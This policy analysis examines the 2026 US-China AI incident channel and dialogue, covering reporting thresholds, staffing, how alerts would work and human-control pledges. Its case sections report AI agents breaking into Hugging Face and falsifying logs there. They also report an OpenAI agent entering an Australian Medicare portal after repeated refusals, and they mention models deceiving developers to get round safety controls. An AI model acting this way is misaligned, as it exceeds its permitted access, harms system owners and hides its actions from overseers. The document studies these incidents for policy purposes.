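Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government issued its own list of results. The White House published its fact sheet late on the 25th. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes and summarises the part on AI. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, and AI is the seventh.

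| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese eight-point list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish the dialogue |
| What they cover | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
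| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to it | Not mentioned |

Both texts promise a dialogue and a channel, but neither defines "incident". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House also did not say when the channel would start operating.

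Their wording is also weaker than what Bessent had proposed five days earlier. He had called for a "notification mechanism", which implies that someone has to notify, but the texts use "communication channel", which doesn't imply that anyone has to use it. They also omit his condition that an incident should affect national security. These changes may only reflect the usual compression of a summit document, and Bessent continued to talk about prompt warnings. But nothing in either text would stop a government from avoiding a duty to report.

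The two governments disagreed over what to call the technology but chose not to pursue the matter. Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry, when asked about this, said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to use the term, and it continued to say "artificial intelligence", as does Xinhua's English bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless while both names refer to the same technology, but it could become a problem if Washington adopts a narrower legal definition of "super intelligence", because the two sides would then have promised to discuss different sets of incidents.

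The dates differ slightly. Read strictly, "by November" means before the month begins, so a session in October would have met the deadline. The Chinese text rules out October. On 28 September the Commerce Ministry used a third version, "before the end of November", which allows either month. All three deadlines had passed by 1 December.

Accounts differ on how many sessions had taken place. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported, citing the US administration, that the November talks would be the first. But the White House fact sheet refers to the "next" exchange, which matches the Chinese count, in which New York was the first.

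### What each government said the dialogue was for

Within days, officials described the purpose of the talks in incompatible ways. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. The next day Trump spoke against working with Xi on AI governance.

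These positions leave room for an incident channel, because a government can warn a rival about a dangerous AI agent without accepting common rules. They leave much less room for the broader dialogue that Guo described. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

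The most detailed public agenda for November came from the Chinese side. On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published it in a post (reprinted by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The post quoted an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been very short in September and the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It proposed that they first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also asked for full Chinese participation in discussions of AI, and for more countries to have a voice.

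The proposal on reporting goes well beyond either September text because it includes consequences for failing to report. It is hard to know how much weight to give the proposal, because it is unclear from the post whether the list came from the negotiators or from the account's own writers, and an unofficial post lets Beijing test an idea without formally proposing it. Washington had published no agenda of its own when World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper, compared the two governments' positions in *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

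### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller American account of the dialogue in New York, at a dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences on AI, and that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

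Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Neither subject had appeared in the September texts. Discussing pre-release tests would extend the talks from incidents to how companies and governments might prevent them. It would also be more sensitive, because an honest description of a test shows a rival what the test misses.

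Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media, says that Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings. He was therefore still describing a channel under construction nearly seven weeks after the summit. According to Ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke in much more general terms at the same dinner, saying that the two countries should make cooperation their main theme, manage their differences and do more together in trade, science and culture.

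Bessent had said that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. The main AI result Bessent announced, in his CNBC interview the next day, was the understanding that people must take part in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report of the interview, does not mention when the incident channel would open.

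The Chinese version was different again. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz, reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. In September the two governments had described the same two arrangements under different names, but after Shenzhen it was unclear whether they were describing the same agreement.

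Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, in which case the dialogue would involve little more than comparing them.

### The November session

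News searches in English and Chinese on 6 December 2026 found no report that the promised November session had taken place.

One Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, had given a date, saying that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade consultations. There is some reason for caution, because the report also says that the governments had promised a second round in the fourth quarter, which is looser than any of the official wordings. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still carried a caption saying that the next dialogue was due that month. The caption may only repeat the September announcement, so it is weak evidence that anyone still expected a meeting.

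The Commerce Ministry's silence is more informative, since the ministry has usually been quick to publicise meetings of the trade teams. On 23 and 24 November, Chinese and American officials held their first talks on farm trade under the new Board of Trade, which the two presidents had agreed to create in May. The ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). It had confirmed September's AI session within four days. If a second AI session took place on 27 November, nine days had passed without the ministry announcing it.

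The session was most likely postponed, perhaps because the Shenzhen summit had taken up the same officials' time. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and Ifeng had reported that the Americans planned to make "super intelligence" a focus of their talks with China at the summit. The governments may also have decided that the summit was enough for November, or held a session without announcing it. A missed date would not breach any treaty, but it would be a poor sign for an arrangement whose purpose is prompt communication.

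There is no public evidence that the incident channel operates either. On 10 November Bessent was still talking about establishing it, and a week later EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff it. The two governments may have exchanged telephone numbers privately, but publicly they have only agreed to set up the channel.

### Talks between other countries

Britain brought China into international talks on AI safety two weeks before the Woodside summit. A Chinese vice-minister attended the meeting that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and China signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration alongside Britain, the United States, the European Union and others. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate internationally, but they did not set up a channel between any two governments.

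The European Union raised AI with China in September 2023, at their High-level Digital Dialogue. That forum deals mainly with regulation and trade in digital goods, so the agenda also included data rules and product safety. It is more like a meeting of regulators than a channel for emergencies.

China's talks with Russia are meant to help the two countries present a common front. In February 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that officials from both countries had held consultations in Beijing on military AI, and said that their approaches were close. On 16 May, two days after the Geneva session, Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that promised regular consultations on AI and open-source technology. They also agreed to coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI rules. Partners have less need of a warning line than rivals do, although a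 Russian AI agent could damage a Chinese hospital as easily as an American agent could.

China has reached a more limited understanding with the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. In November 2026 Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. They also promised to keep talking about export controls, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. The statement probably appeals to Beijing because it supports a role for the United Nations, China's preferred forum, and continues talks on the machines China wants to buy.

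The strategic stability dialogue was an obvious place for the United States and Russia to discuss military AI, but the United States suspended it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen could have been another. Xi called there for crisis communication mechanisms, which would suit AI incidents well, but it is not clear that the three leaders discussed such incidents. Bessent attributed the understanding on military decisions to Trump and Xi alone.

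### What the unofficial talks supplied

Experts from both countries kept meeting while their governments were not holding talks. On 28 February 2025, weeks into the new Trump administration, a China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue held its third meeting, by video. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists participants well connected in Beijing, including Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet.

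That October, a separate group of former officials, academics and industry experts spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations organised the meeting, the eighth in the series, with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the points on which participants agreed, including on AI and communication between governments, whereas the official session in Geneva had produced no joint text.

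The unofficial talks may also have supplied some of the agenda. The day after the New York meeting, Sun Chenghao of CISS, the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism would need named points of contact, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergencies. Sun argued that it could work without strategic trust, because the two sides would only have to acknowledge that they were vulnerable to the same things. Less than two weeks later, Yuyuan Tantian put classification and reporting at the top of its list for November and said that it had talked to central participants in the Track II dialogue. The overlap suggests a link, but anyone designing such a channel would reach these questions first, and Bessent had already proposed the mechanism itself.

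Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others might later adopt. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, so the state's regulators could learn a good deal from such an exchange. But a state cannot speak for the United States in a crisis and would have to pass anything urgent to Washington.

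After the Beijing summit, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) examined what Track II exchanges could contribute once officials were talking again. These exchanges are useful partly because they are private, but privacy also makes their influence hard to measure. The October 2025 discussions were off the record, so outsiders can seldom trace ideas from them into government texts.

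## What an AI incident channel would report, and how an alert would work

Washington and Beijing have not published a rule for what to report through the incident channel. Analysts have suggested several, which differ mainly on whether an AI system must already have caused harm before a government has to send a notice.

### Tests for a reportable incident

Triolo focuses on what the AI system did. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan focuses on damage instead, and expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, Chan's colleague at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She also thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear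 command and control (the systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces) or similarly critical infrastructure.

These proposals and the reasons for having a channel suggest five possible tests for deciding which events to report: whether the event caused harm across a border, how severe it was, whether an AI system acted autonomously, whether the other side could mistake it for an attack, and whether it affected nuclear or critical systems.

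Harm across a border is the easiest reporting threshold to defend, because neither government has much reason to tell a rival about an accident at home. But an AI agent loose on the internet can reach another country long before it damages anything there, and a notice sent only after the damage would come too late to help anyone prevent it.

A severity threshold keeps trivial incidents out of the channel. Between May and August 2026, for example, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk's (2026) summary of a New York Times story. Few people would alert a foreign government about that. But it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. California's law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026),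 in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a breach harming 10,000 people could fall below both figures. They prefer the EU's rules for incidents at financial firms, which use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption.

Triolo's test, autonomous action, would trigger an alert earlier. An agent usually breaks in before it does damage, so the other side may still have time to protect itself. But the test does not cover people who use AI as a tool, and used alone it could produce many notices. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models on one day in September.

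Whether an incident could be mistaken for an attack is the reporting test closest to a channel's purpose. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one could misread a technical event as an attack, EconoTimes reported. But to apply this test, the sender has to guess how the other government would see the incident. The visa forms were a curiosity because an American company's agents sent them to an American department. If a Chinese company's agents had been filling in forms on that website for three months, officials in Washington would probably have suspected espionage.

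An effect on nuclear or critical systems is the least controversial trigger and the rarest. The two sides would need a list of critical sectors. They could name hospitals or electricity in general without revealing which sites matter most.

Gomez and colleagues tested a framework of eight criteria, applied in order, on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. Under the framework, each incident leads to an international response, a lower-level alert, or neither. Three kinds of event automatically call for an international response, even if no one has yet been harmed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox.

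Five of the ten incidents called for an international response and two for an alert. The three that triggered neither included a military targeting case, which was excluded because existing rules exempt military systems, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. An incident involving a misaligned autonomous agent called only for an alert. The same team wrote the rules and chose the cases, so the exercise is better evidence of where such rules fail than of how often. The military exemption still matters for the US-China channel, because a civilian office might have no authority to report on a military system even when it caused the worst accident.

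Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a definition for this channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. An incident would be a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and clearly hostile acts by a state, which they would leave to other channels. Excluding hostile state acts settles an ambiguity in Sisson's second category. A government is unlikely to report its own attack, but both governments may want to hear about an attack by criminals or terrorists.

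The IAPS definition is probably too narrow, because a small intrusion can frighten a government even if it doesn't require a large-scale response. Combining the definition with the other tests would make it more workable. A reportable incident would then be a discrete event in which an AI system has entered or damaged systems in the other country, or seems about to, and which is either severe or easy to mistake for an attack. Anything affecting nuclear command and control would qualify regardless of the damage.

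### Four hard cases

The events of 2026 show how much depends on the choice of test. The entries below are judgements, and some of them are close.

| Case | Harm across a border | Severe | Autonomous action | Easy to mistake for an attack | Nuclear or critical systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Indirect at most | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australian Medicare portal | Yes, but minor | No | Yes | Yes | Marginal |
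| Crime with a downloadable model | Often | Depends on the crime | Usually not | Yes | Depends on the target |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | None so far | Potentially very | No | No | Potentially |

In July, an American company's agents broke into the platform of Hugging Face, another American company, so a rule that requires foreign harm would probably have produced no notice. Triolo's wording would have produced one, because it covers intrusions "in either country". His version seems better here, because developers around the world use the platform, and while nearly 700 agents were active on it, foreign governments had good reason to ask whether the agents had gone anywhere else. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's systems mistakenly attacked numerous other platforms that month.

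The review that OpenAI began after July found an older case in Australia. In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research spending on medicines entered a government portal for Medicare statistics after the site had repeatedly refused it access. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", so a severity threshold would have kept the case off the channel. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it personally with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which suggests that governments care about intrusion itself, even when its impact is small.

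Crimes committed with freely downloadable models are harder to handle. Suppose someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to rob an American bank. The developer cannot see what happens on the thief's computer, and as Brookings noted, users can modify such models without the developer knowing, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Bessent, however, has described the channel as covering serious incidents involving each side's own models, and he said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. If the country that produced the model must send the notice, China will be held responsible for crimes it could not have known about. A better rule would require notice from whichever government learns of the incident first, which here would usually be the victim's. The developer could still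 help afterwards by explaining how the model behaves.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries did not involve an accident or an escaped agent, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that the National Security Agency had spoken days before the announcement of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

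This is not an incident under any definition based on events, though it may matter more than the other three cases put together. Washington would have had strong reasons not to tell Beijing early, because a weakness in widely used cryptography could be valuable to a spy agency, and a rival's mathematicians would learn even from a vague warning that there is something to find. A public announcement at least reaches everyone who has repairs to make, so discoveries of this kind probably belong in the ordinary process for disclosing security flaws. That would change if someone stole the methods and began to use them, because there would then be an event to report and both countries could be victims.

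### What governments hear from companies

In all four cases, private companies or criminals knew the important facts before any government did. A developer can see what its model did but often cannot see the harm that followed. A hospital or bank that sees the harm may not know that AI caused it. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* therefore argues that a threshold works only if it is clear who has which data at each point in an incident.

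The Medicare case has an unusually full public record, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the mailbox, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

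The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

The news took about three months to reach the prime minister's office. For nearly eight weeks, apparently no one knew. OpenAI then took four weeks to send its email, and the news spent the last nine days in Australia's bureaucracy. Marles had met Altman about a week before the email arrived. A perfect channel between Washington and Canberra could have saved a few days at the end. It could have saved weeks only if OpenAI had told Washington in August.

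OpenAI now publishes reports of misbehaviour by its models, but it puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The delay can be sensible because the victim may need time to repair its systems, but it means voluntary publication will be slowest for the incidents that foreign governments most want to hear about.

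Legal duties to report vary a good deal in what triggers them and how fast the report must arrive.

| Jurisdiction | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
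| European Union, AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of computer networks | A cybersecurity incident above a set grade, whether or not AI is involved | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

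New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

The American and European rules mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found that only California's clause on deceiving the developer requires one without harm. That clause might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents falsified logs, but OpenAI probably had no duty under California law to report the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody. China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules seem to be written for the operator of the affected network. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into an American hospital's network might have no incident on its own network to report.

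California's reports would also have to pass through state and federal offices before reaching a diplomat. Companies file them confidentially through a portal run by the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The state may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). The public will see only a summary, which the office starts producing in 2027, and legislators may get reports with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

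A federal duty would close much of this gap, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering one. Australia's plans go further, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* noted that it was unclear how long they would have.

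Karson and Koh don't think the channel should wait for any of this. They accept that knowing too little about incidents at home could cause confusion, but argue that building a channel also takes time and that the risks are growing faster than the reporting systems. They are probably right about the timing, since the two governments can agree on a message format while their companies' reporting duties are still incomplete, as long as neither treats the other's silence as proof that nothing has happened.

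### Who would staff each end

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, lead for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would support it. CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers, so it knows whom to call. For China, they propose the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, though they also suggest that the CAC could lead.

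Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises the obvious objection, an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. CAISI understands models better than any other part of the US government, but it cannot give companies orders, and all its agreements are voluntary. The National Security Agency has both skill and influence, but it is an awkward contact for a rival because it is an intelligence agency. China's Foreign Ministry can speak for the country but lacks technical staff. The China AI Safety and Development Association is sometimes treated as CAISI's counterpart, but it is a network of institutions and does not test models itself.

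The CAC probably comes closest to having both technical knowledge and political power. It supervises security assessments of Chinese models, works with the national computer emergency team, and sits under a party commission that gives it a short route to Xi. It also runs China's internet censorship, and its director is a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, so American officials may not want to send it details of weaknesses in computer systems.

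Alternatively, the trade teams could keep the channel as well as the dialogue. That would give it political weight, but Asia Society points out that Bessent's staff is small and that the Treasury has little experience with AI. Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. The two governments have not said which option they prefer or set a time limit for sending an alert.

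### One alert, step by step

Take the hospital case again, this time with an American company's agent, a Chinese hospital and a working channel.

Neither side can send an alert until someone notices the incident. If the company's monitoring works, the American side knows first. If it doesn't, the first sign may be screens failing across a hospital, and Beijing should then send the first message, asking what happened. The channel therefore needs a form for enquiries as well as one for warnings. In the Medicare case neither side noticed for weeks. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told ThePrint that a useful start would be a channel in which both sides share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents. That might catch some incidents that each side would miss alone.

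The next step is attribution, which means working out which system was responsible and whether anyone intended the result. The company's records may identify its agent within hours. Establishing intent would take longer, because American officials would have to make sure that none of their own military or intelligence agencies was involved, and the people on watch may not have clearance to know. Karson and Koh would keep attribution off the channel and send only technical facts, which is faster but leaves out what Beijing most wants to hear. A sensible compromise would be an early factual notice, followed by a statement from a senior official once the agencies have answered.

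Then someone must approve the text. Lawyers may worry about liability, the company about trade secrets, and intelligence officials about revealing how the government found out. If they argue about this during the crisis, they could easily lose a day. The two governments could avoid most of this delay by agreeing on a form in advance. It might cover the time of the event, the kind of system, the observed effects, whether the event is continuing, what the recipient can do to limit the damage, and whom to call. The sender could complete it without explaining how the agent got in. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late but otherwise a fair model. It listed what the agent had reached and what OpenAI had found no sign of, and it offered a briefing and evidence.

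Setting up a call on the existing Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that AI has cut the time between the detection of a weakness and its first exploitation to about 10 hours. On those figures, attackers could exploit a weakness well before the call took place. Sending written notices over a permanently staffed link would avoid this delay, and a call could follow later.

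The recipient must also be sure the message is genuine. OpenAI's warning waited a day and a half partly because it arrived in a mailbox that also attracts hoaxes. A forged notice on an international channel would be more dangerous, because an attacker could send "this was an accident" in another government's name and gain several hours. A dedicated line between known terminals helps, as do digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who wrote a message. Because signatures depend on cryptography, the December announcement is a reason to build the channel on the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect.

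A reply can come in two parts. The first would confirm receipt, which commits the recipient to nothing and could be automatic. In the second, the recipient would describe what it has observed and ask for whatever it needs, such as help identifying the agent's traffic. Beijing might hesitate over this part, because a detailed answer would reveal how much its defenders can see. It might also decline to reply, as happened with calls on earlier lines.

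Follow-up usually takes the longest. The sender should correct its first notice as it learns more, and say when it believes the agent has stopped. Technical staff can then compare records, as OpenAI and Canberra did at their briefing. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body to review each incident, modelled on the two militaries' maritime talks. The two sides would also use it to agree on definitions and exchange information between incidents. Reviews of small incidents may prove more useful than the alerts, because each side would learn how the other behaves before anything serious happens.

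### How far an alert should reassure

The recipient of an "accident" notice still has to decide whether to believe it. Invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Before any message arrives, officials in Beijing put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. They think Washington would send an accident alert in 80% of real accidents, and in 30% of attacks to disguise them.

Imagine 100 events like this one. Seventy are accidents, and 56 of them produce an alert. Thirty are attacks, and 9 of those produce one too. Beijing would therefore receive 65 alerts, of which 9 were false. In the notation of probability theory:

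P(attack | alert) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 14%

An alert more than halves Beijing's suspicion of an attack. Silence raises it to 60%, because 21 of the 35 incidents followed by silence are attacks and the other 14 are accidents.

If attackers send alerts as often as the innocent do, an alert gives Beijing no reason to change its estimate. With both rates at 80%, 24 of every 80 alerts come from attackers, which is the 30% Beijing started with. The strength of the evidence depends entirely on the ratio between the two rates, so an alert is more useful when it contains something an attacker would not want to give, such as details that let the hospital lock the agent out. Sending those details would end the attack, while an attacker loses almost nothing by sending a bare assurance.

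Having a channel makes matters worse in the 14 accidents that produced no alert. Beijing's estimate would stay at 30% if there were no channel, because nobody would expect a message. Once a channel exists, the American government looks guiltier for sending no alert, even when it has heard nothing from the company.

Suppose companies report so slowly that Washington can send an alert in only 40% of accidents. An alert then lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 24%, and silence raises it only to 33%. Slow reporting has made the channel much less informative. This becomes dangerous if Beijing doesn't know about the delays, because officials who still assume the 80% rate will read silence as a 60% chance of attack instead of 33%. Each government therefore has an interest in telling the other how good its domestic reporting is, even if doing so is embarrassing.

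Nobody knows the real rates, and there will be too few incidents to estimate them for a long time. The starting figure would depend mostly on the state of relations that week. If Beijing had started at 80%, the same alert would have lowered the figure only to 60%.

### Silence, false alarms and secrets

A government may also stay silent because it hopes the victim will never find out. Australian agencies did not detect the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them, so the company might have avoided trouble by not reporting it. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, although federal police later said no investigation had begun. In the numerical example, silence raised suspicion only because Beijing already knew something had happened. If the victim has noticed nothing, silence raises no suspicion, at least until somebody finds the logs.

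Rival governments have further reasons not to report incidents. An alert about an American model could give Beijing an argument for keeping American products out of other countries, and members of Congress might demand to know why the administration told China before them. The two governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of fault, much as Australia plans to treat companies more leniently if they report in time. That promise would be hard to keep after an accident that killed people, but it might hold for the smaller incidents that would make up most reports.

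False alarms, however, are a reason to send fewer warnings. If officials send a notice whenever an agent does something odd, the recipients will stop reading closely, and a mistaken warning could lead a hospital to shut down systems that were working. Karson and Koh still want regular, non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. Grading the messages by urgency would meet both needs. Staff could send routine reports every week and reserve an urgent grade for incidents that need someone to act within hours. They would also need to be able to withdraw a warning quickly and to avoid punishing the people who sent it, because a watch officer who gets into trouble over one false alarm will wait too long the next time.

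Even an honest and accurate alert reveals information that a rival could use. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so a notice to a rival would have disclosed the model's existence and some of its capabilities. The date of discovery shows how long the company's monitoring took to find the problem. If the government learned of the incident by spying, the notice may expose the source. Information about a weakness can be the most sensitive, because both countries often run the same software and the recipient could use the warning to attack others before it repairs its own systems.

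Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects this kind of information, and Chan expects the two sides to start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. It is reasonable to limit reports to effects and timing. A hospital needs to know which systems to disconnect and whether the danger is over, and it can usually act on that without learning how the agent got in. But if the hospital has to repair the weakness itself, the sender must choose between keeping the secret and protecting the patients, whatever the message format.

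## The promise to keep humans in control of weapons

The Lima pledge of November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 covers military decisions generally, but what it forbids is less clear.

### What the two pledges require

The Lima commitment is short, and the US and Chinese governments word it almost identically. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same phrase appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both accounts add that the two countries should be prudent in developing military AI. The formal Chinese readout, reprinted by the newsletter Pekingnology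 in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, keeps the nuclear phrase but omits the line about military AI. Beijing may only have wanted a shorter text, but it was evidently less eager to record the wider promise.

There is no such text for Shenzhen. The American version is what Bessent told CNBC, and his wording varied. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said people must be involved before any major operation is launched. The first statement covers every military decision an AI system makes, including one drone's choice of target, while the other two would let machines take smaller actions without human involvement.

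The Chinese account is even vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua Xi's line about keeping AI under human control, which appears in a sentence about safety risks. A government could agree to it as a safeguard against runaway AI agents without considering who approves an air strike.

| | Lima, both accounts | Shenzhen, American account | Shenzhen, Chinese account |
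|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" ones | None in particular |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved | Keep AI under control |
| Who committed to it | Both presidents | Both presidents, according to Bessent | Xi, as a proposal to Trump |
| Form | Written accounts by both governments | A television interview | A written account by one government |

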